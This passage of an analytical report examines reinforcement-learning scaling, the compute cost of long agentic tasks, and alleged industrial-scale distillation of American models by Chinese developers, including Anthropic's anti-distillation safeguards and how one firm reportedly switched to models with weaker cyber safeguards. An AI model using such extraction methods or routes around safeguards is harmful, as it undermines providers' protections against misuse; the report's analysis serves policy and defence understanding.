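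Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, and it predicted the rest closely. But they studied mainly mathematics. Cheng and colleagues compared the curve with a simpler rule that has no ceiling:

$$R(C)=R_0+b\log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here C_ref is a reference amount of compute, R₀ is the score at that amount, and b is the number of points added by each tenfold increase in compute. Under this rule, a follower that uses a tenth of the leader's compute scores b points lower, however much the leader uses.

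They fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps of their Qwen runs, then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the model also trained on programming levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicts. Both formulas forecast mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning. The two formulas are almost indistinguishable over a short period of training, so a developer may not know that a run is near a ceiling until it reaches one.

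Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model improved in line with the rule that has no ceiling. It measured the improvement on the problems the model trained on, and plotted it against the number of training steps. Steps can take more compute as attempts get longer, so each tenfold increase in compute might improve the model less than Meta's chart suggests.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, found a similar pattern outside language models. The researchers trained agents to play two video games and compared their scores on the same levels using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Ten times more compute added 241 rating points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, the agent with more compute would do better on roughly four levels out of five. Small experiments predicted the results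 of runs up to 100 times as large, which would help a follower that can run only small experiments. But in one game the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that such rules exist for every environment.

### Why long tasks cost more

The figures for longer attempts come from single mathematics problems. With slightly more than twice the length limit, the model took 4.4 times as long to get halfway to its performance ceiling. An agent's attempt can be many times longer than that limit.

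Longer attempts are also more likely to fail, and RL needs successes to reinforce. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of one success is

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

Suppose a model writes 12,000 tokens for each attempt at a mathematics problem and solves it half the time. Each success takes 24,000 tokens on average. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens at each of 200 steps, and finishes one task in 20, writes 4 million tokens for each success, about 167 times as many. This doesn't count the files and test results it has to read. A developer can raise the agent's success rate by first fine-tuning it on a teacher's runs.

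It isn't clear how longer tasks affect the rate at which RL improves a model as compute grows. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Hilton and colleagues, who found that longer tasks multiply the compute RL needs by some factor but don't change the rate at which further compute helps. If that also holds for language models, longer tasks don't change the ratio between what a leader and a follower must spend to improve. Both must spend more, though, and the follower is more likely to run out of money or chips first.

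Long attempts take time as well as compute. In a simple set-up, the system can't update the model until the slowest attempt finishes. ScaleRL avoids most of this waiting by having some chips generate attempts while others train the model. The generating chips receive each new version of the model immediately, even halfway through an attempt. Training can run at most eight updates ahead of generation. This is another published method that a follower can use, but it works less well if a single attempt takes hours, because training then reaches that limit and has to pause.

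### What a shortage of chips does to RL

Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up used 64 of its 80 chips to generate attempts and the other 16 to update the model. Generating attempts is the same kind of work as answering customers, so a developer short of chips has to choose between serving customers and training its next model.

Chinese developers face this choice more often than American ones. According to The Economist's October article, each of America's technology giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. This gap hardly mattered for R1, because DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips in a little over eight days. An RL run 100 times as large would take more than two years on the same chips, and finishing it in the same time as R1-Zero would take 51,200 chips.

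A chip shortage therefore delays a follower more as runs grow. With a tenth of the leader's chips, a follower needs about 80 days for a run that takes the leader eight days, which is a manageable delay. If the leader's run takes three months, the follower needs two and a half years, and the result will be out of date long before it is finished.

Followers can ease this somewhat. Attempts don't depend on each other, so a developer can spread them over older chips, several data centres or machines that its customers leave idle at night. Initial training is harder to split up because its chips have to exchange results constantly. But SemiAnalysis describes new bottlenecks throughout the infrastructure as RL grows, and the sandboxes in which agents work need ordinary processors and memory as well as AI chips.

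### Which part a follower can repeat cheaply

The method is easy to reproduce. GRPO can be written in two short formulas, its best-known weaknesses have published fixes, and a developer can follow any of several technical reports to merge specialist models. The early gains also take little compute, because RL improves performance fastest early in training. Several companies could match o1 within months because its method was easy to reproduce and its gains came from this early stage.

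Scale is harder to copy than the recipe, and the table of GPU-hours shows that this matters mainly when attempts are long. If a leader spends 150,000 GPU-hours and a follower spends 15,000 with the same recipe and base model, the follower gets 97% of the possible gain with short attempts and the leader gets almost all of it. With longer attempts, the follower gets 63% and the leader 99%. The follower falls behind with longer attempts only because the training needs more compute than it has.

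The claim that RL is cheap once the recipe is known fit early 2025 well, but it becomes less accurate as leading developers move to longer tasks. It is hard to say how much less, because the best public measurements of how RL scales come from mathematics and short programs. Khatri and colleagues left agents to future work, and the developers with the most experience training agents have little reason to publish their costs.

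## What followers have done and how far behind they are

American developers and government agencies allege that followers became more interested in the leaders' outputs as the leaders moved to RL. If RL had made those outputs nearly useless for training, followers should have lost interest in them.

### The alleged campaigns

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. The first three rows of the table come from its February 2026 disclosure, and the others from what it reported in September. An exchange is one request to Claude and Claude's reply. All the counts are minimums.

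| Company | Period | Exchanges | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Before late February 2026 | 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Coding sessions, data for SFT and RL |
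| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Reasoning traces, agentic tasks, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | Reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Reasoning traces |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, training tasks, cyber skills |

The five campaigns from the September report total about 190 million exchanges. SCSP, an American think tank, reports in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that in June Anthropic had attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures can't be added.

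Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as too few to matter. DeepSeek allegedly made about 80 times as many in two weeks of July, which weakens his objection. But some of this traffic served DeepSeek's customers. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and collected the exchanges for training.

An exchange is also less than a full training example. An agent sends a new request after each tool result, so if a task takes 50 steps, 151 million exchanges would amount to about 3 million runs. Some exchanges only process data that a company already has. Anthropic says Zhipu made more than 3 million exchanges in ten days, mostly to clean up reasoning traces it had collected. Even after these deductions, the largest campaign probably produced far more than the 100,000 runs that Raoof and colleagues used to train their best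 agent.

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A. In it, they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies wrote that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop.

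According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory alleges that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 outputs to improve Qwen at customer service and agentic work. It also alleges that StepFun wanted coding and agentic skills for its Step 4 model, and that Zhipu took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop step-by-step reasoning.

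The account of DeepSeek's campaign conflicts with the models' release dates. As SecureWorld summarises it, the campaign contributed to the training of V3 and R1 and targeted Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, among others. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any of those three models came out. Their outputs could have helped with later versions but can't explain the original R1, the model that started the debate.

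Token counts also can't prove that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy, because they don't show what share of a model's skill came from those tokens. DeepSeek credits almost all the gains in one stage of V4.1-Flash's training to its own tasks and environments. DeepSeek has an obvious reason to say so, but the advisory's figures don't contradict it.

Some evidence comes from Chinese developers and researchers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training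 material in languages other than Chinese. A February 2026 paper describes using GPT-4o's plans to train a smaller model to coordinate several agents.

These documents show that the practice is common and that researchers have discussed it openly. But the projects are far smaller than the alleged campaigns, and training a small model for one purpose is different from building one that rivals the leading models.

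### Replies from China, and what the accusers want

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told China's *National Business Daily* in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's allegations in October.

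The Chinese government has mostly defended distillation. After a White House memo made similar accusations in April, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", as PC Gamer reported. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitments. On 1 August, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical magazine, presented distillation as a legitimate way to keep AI open to all countries, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven.

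Beijing also promotes distillation at home. A national manufacturing policy published in January supports using it to build small, cheap models for factories. Reuters found no documents in which the government told companies to distill American models.

The accusers have interests too. Anthropic sells models that compete with the Chinese ones, and it has long supported American export controls on chips. In February it argued that distillation campaigns make those controls look less effective than they are and strengthen the case for them. It has also asked Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal.

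Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* reports that the government's advisory is part of a wider policy effort and came shortly before American and Chinese officials were due to discuss AI security. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the alleged distillation campaigns. SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed them.

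American officials also disagree about what distillation achieves. One told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. But White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in the April memo that foreign developers who rely on it should have little confidence in their models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

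Anthropic's counts may still be right, but SCSP, which supports stronger protection for American models, warns that nobody outside the company has verified them.

### What the demand for agents' outputs shows

Even if the exact volumes are wrong, the alleged targets suggest what followers wanted to copy. They mostly sought examples of coding, tool use, long tasks and reasoning, the skills that leaders develop with RL. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. That speed suggests MiniMax thought RL-trained skills could be learned from a model's text.

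So followers seem to believe these outputs are useful. Their belief is evidence because they can test a batch of data on their own models before collecting more.

But it doesn't show how much they gained. A company might collect outputs that raise its model's scores by only a point if producing equally good data itself would cost more, and it may discard most of what it collects. A developer rushing to release a model will also value saving a month of work, even if it could have reached the same result alone. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some Chinese developers distilled Claude "just to be fast", because they lacked chips and good data.

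Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, according to an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times. This suggests that text from American models reached their training data, but it doesn't show that they gained the American models' abilities. The student models that Gudibande and colleagues trained in 2023 sounded like ChatGPT but gained almost none of its abilities.

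### How much distillation shortens the lag

Anthropic found in its own tests that a student model could make significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The student could also gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities from exchanges that had little to do with those subjects, presumably because better general reasoning helps in all subjects. This suggests that blocking questions about a dangerous subject only partly prevents a student from gaining capabilities in it.

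But Anthropic's September report gives no scores. The phrase "fewer exchanges" is also vague, because the campaigns in the report range from about 400,000 exchanges to 151 million. The report also lacks the important comparison for a follower, which is with a student whose developer spent the same money on RL or on its own data.

The Economist article put Chinese AI about three to six months behind the best American models. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. The article doesn't explain how he reached this estimate, so it is best treated as an expert's judgement.

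DeepSeek's researchers reportedly made a similar estimate. According to CafeF's *Anthropic và OpenAI chặn chưng cất dữ liệu*, a Vietnamese article relaying a report by The Information, they concluded internally that the lag would grow from between three and six months to about nine if every distillation channel closed. Nine months is twice the middle of that range, so the two estimates agree. The estimates may not be independent, but DeepSeek's researchers are better placed than most to know how much outside data helps their models.

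If both estimates are right, distillation saves followers roughly three to six months. That is large compared with the current lag, but without distillation followers would still be less than a year behind. This fits better with Lambert's view that followers do much of the work themselves than with the claim that copying is the core of their strategy.

In both estimates, losing distillation delays followers once, but it could also slow their progress permanently. A follower that progressed at 80% of the leader's speed without a teacher would fall another 2.4 months behind each year, so a lag of 4.5 months would reach nine in almost two years and keep growing. Which happens depends on whether followers can replace the teacher with their own data and environments.

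### ByteDance's decision to stop

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is one of the few followers to reject distilling other companies' models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from doing so at a staff meeting in July 2026. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, paraphrasing Zhang as saying that distillation only reproduces what Claude can already do, so it could help ByteDance keep closing the gap but was unlikely ever to put it ahead.

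According to the Economist article, Zhang acknowledged that the choice was causing ByteDance to fall behind. ByteDance has large revenues from other businesses and can afford to develop its own data, so the fact that it is still falling behind seems to support the idea that distillation matters a great deal.

The timing complicates that reading, because a ban announced in July can't already have produced weaker models. AI Under Heaven also notes that ByteDance had banned distillation of closed models in 2023. If its staff obeyed that rule, the July decision changed only what they could do with open models. Zhang's remark makes more sense as a comment on three years without closed teachers. On that reading, ByteDance fell behind rivals that allegedly had such teachers, but other differences between the companies could also explain the gap.

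### What happened after the leaders tightened access

Starting in late August 2026, Anthropic added restrictions that make Claude's hidden reasoning harder to extract. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that these measures reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives the reduction as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted.

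The measures might cost Anthropic about 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to the Economist article, so the company probably doesn't regard them as a mere gesture. But Anthropic measured the reduction itself, on its own service. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that no one has audited the figure, and that it doesn't show whether distillers gave up or turned to other providers.

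A 99% cut can also leave a lot of data. Alibaba's campaign averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day. At 1% of that rate, it would collect about 1.5 million exchanges in three months. In its risk report, Anthropic treats about 10,000 transcripts as enough for successful distillation if the student improves. The restrictions also mainly protect reasoning, but Kopiczko and colleagues' small agents improved greatly from a closed model's actions and short summaries.

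Chinese researchers interviewed by the news site 36Kr described a similar effect. CafeF reports that data they used to get in one attempt now takes up to ten, and that they still have to filter and clean it. This would make each example much more expensive but still obtainable.

By late November, the restrictions appeared to have slowed some developers. The Business Times carried a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Zhipu had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot.

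These reports are the best available evidence that the restrictions matter, but they don't show how much of the delay came from lost data. A 3-trillion-parameter model is hard to train in any case, and developers often miss their release dates.

Followers have also started to look for other models to distill. Moonshot has reportedly begun to distill Google's and Meta's models, whose latest versions are attractive teachers. Zhipu allegedly made a similar switch earlier in the year. After Claude Fable 5's safeguards spoiled its attempt to learn cyber skills, it turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. A leader that protects only its own outputs can therefore lose revenue while followers learn from its competitors.

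ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are also hiring doctors, lawyers and other experts to write questions and training data, according to CafeF. Interconnected had predicted that an industry for this work would appear in China once there was demand. That industry will take time to build, so the restrictions may have their largest effect in the first year.

The American agencies also recommended giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, for example by reducing the depth of the reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues doubted that any provider would accept the loss of accuracy needed to do lasting harm to a student model. Altering answers only for suspected accounts would avoid most of that loss. But SecureWorld warns that a provider could mistake a large business customer or a benchmarking project for a distiller, and that customer wouldn't know why its answers had become worse.

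### Measuring the lag

One way to estimate the lag is to take a follower's score on a test and find out when a leader first reached it. Researchers often use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. SCSP gives approximate values for the gap between the best American and Chinese models, most of them read off a chart. The leading score rose from about 142 in January 2025 to 163 for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. That is about 15 points a year, and dividing each gap by this rate gives a rough lag in months:

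| Date | American lead in points | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 | – |
| January 2025 (R1) | 3 | 2 months |
| November 2025 | 9 | 7 months |
| Mid-2026 (Fable 5 and Kimi K3) | 5 | 4 months |

The last row matches Epoch AI's own estimate of about four months for 2026. The rate doesn't cover 2023, so the first row has no figure in months.

The lag grew during 2025, when leaders were scaling up RL, but shrank in the first half of 2026. If the growth of RL steadily protected leaders, the lag should have kept growing. Followers' own RL could explain the narrowing, but so could distillation, since the largest alleged distillation campaign began in the spring, and the index can't separate the two.

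More recent figures show a wider gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed also cites a different index, by the company Artificial Analysis, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points in November and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

The new restrictions had little time to affect GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released by early October. The wider gap may instead come mostly from Anthropic's progress. If followers had slowed to 80% of the leader's speed in September, the lag would have grown by only about 0.6 months by December, too little for any of these measures to detect.

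A follower's lag also grows between its releases and shrinks with each new one. Suppose a follower is four months behind when it releases a model, and it releases its next model six months later. Just before that second release it is ten months behind, because the leader has kept improving, and its average lag over the period is seven months. If it released a model only once a year, its average lag would be ten months, even if each model were still four months behind at release. Moonshot fears an interval of a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. In practice, other followers' releases fill some of these gaps.

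### Whether followers lag further on agentic tasks

If long RL runs give leaders skills that are hard to copy, followers should be further behind on agentic and long tasks than on others. Cyber tasks are a good test because finding and exploiting a flaw in a program usually takes many steps. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that followers are four to seven months behind on these tasks. Epoch estimates an overall lag of about four months, so the lag on cyber tasks may be slightly longer.

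The US government's AI standards centre has also tested GLM-5.3. It rated the model the most cyber-capable open-weights model so far and found that it could build complete exploits, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic cites this as a danger of distillation. The result shows that a follower has reached a high level in an agentic skill, but it doesn't show how far GLM-5.3 is behind the leaders, because the rating compares it with other open models.

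Zhipu could have reached that level in two ways. It allegedly distilled cyber skills from an American model, and it had also built thousands of software and command-line environments for its own RL. Cyber tasks suit RL because a program can check whether an exploit works.

Agentic coding has the same advantage, because followers can draw on millions of public software faults. Coding was also a main target of the alleged campaigns. A short lag in coding would therefore be consistent with successful distillation, successful RL or both. It might also overstate how well followers' models work on private programs that look nothing like public ones.

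Problems in the physics test CritPt need expert knowledge and are hard to grade. K2-Horizon scored poorly on CritPt but well on a banking test for agents, which suggests that followers struggle more where good graders are scarce than where tasks have many steps. GLM-5.2 scored better on CritPt, so not all followers share this weakness.

A more direct test of the prediction would compare the length of the tasks that agents can finish. If the leaders' agents can handle tasks of length H and the follower's agents tasks of length h, and the leaders double their length every D months, then

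$$\text{lag}=D\log_2\frac{H}{h}$$

With a doubling time of four months, a follower that manages tasks half as long is four months behind, and one that manages tasks a quarter as long is eight months behind. A large difference in task length can therefore mean a short lag. This lag would support the prediction only if it were longer than the lag on short questions and grew over time.

### Other reasons for a long or short lag

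These figures are hard to interpret mainly because followers have far fewer advanced chips. Even if distillation worked perfectly, followers would probably fall further behind on agents because their own RL would still need more computing power than they have.

Limits on access can affect both the measured lag and the real one. Claude Fable 5 has strong safeguards against cyber misuse, so evaluators who have only the public version may underestimate its cyber skill and report too short a lag. The same safeguards stop followers from learning that skill, which should make the real lag longer.

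A lag based on public models understates the leaders' advantage because it leaves out models they haven't released publicly. Anthropic, for example, doesn't offer Mythos 5 to the general public, and says it has seen no attempts to distill it. If a follower matches one of Mythos 5's skills before any leader offers that skill publicly, distillation of a public model is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

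*Tuning to benchmarks* can make a lag look shorter than it is. A developer that trains on tasks similar to a public test will do better on that test than on unfamiliar work. Leaders do this too, but a follower has a particularly strong reason to if it needs to convince customers that it has caught up.

These causes will be even harder to separate in 2027, because a new American rule on chips took effect on 19 November 2026, less than three months after Anthropic's restrictions began. The rule requires overseas data centres to get a licence before they provide Chinese companies with more computing power than that of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. DeepSeek's 512-chip run for R1-Zero would have been under this limit, but the much larger runs that leaders now use would exceed it.

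Comparing individual companies may help separate the effects of losing access to teacher models from those of losing access to chips. Moonshot rents most of its computing power and prefers overseas providers, so it stands to lose both. A developer with enough chips in China would lose only the teacher models. If that developer kept pace while Moonshot fell behind, the chip rule would be the more likely cause.
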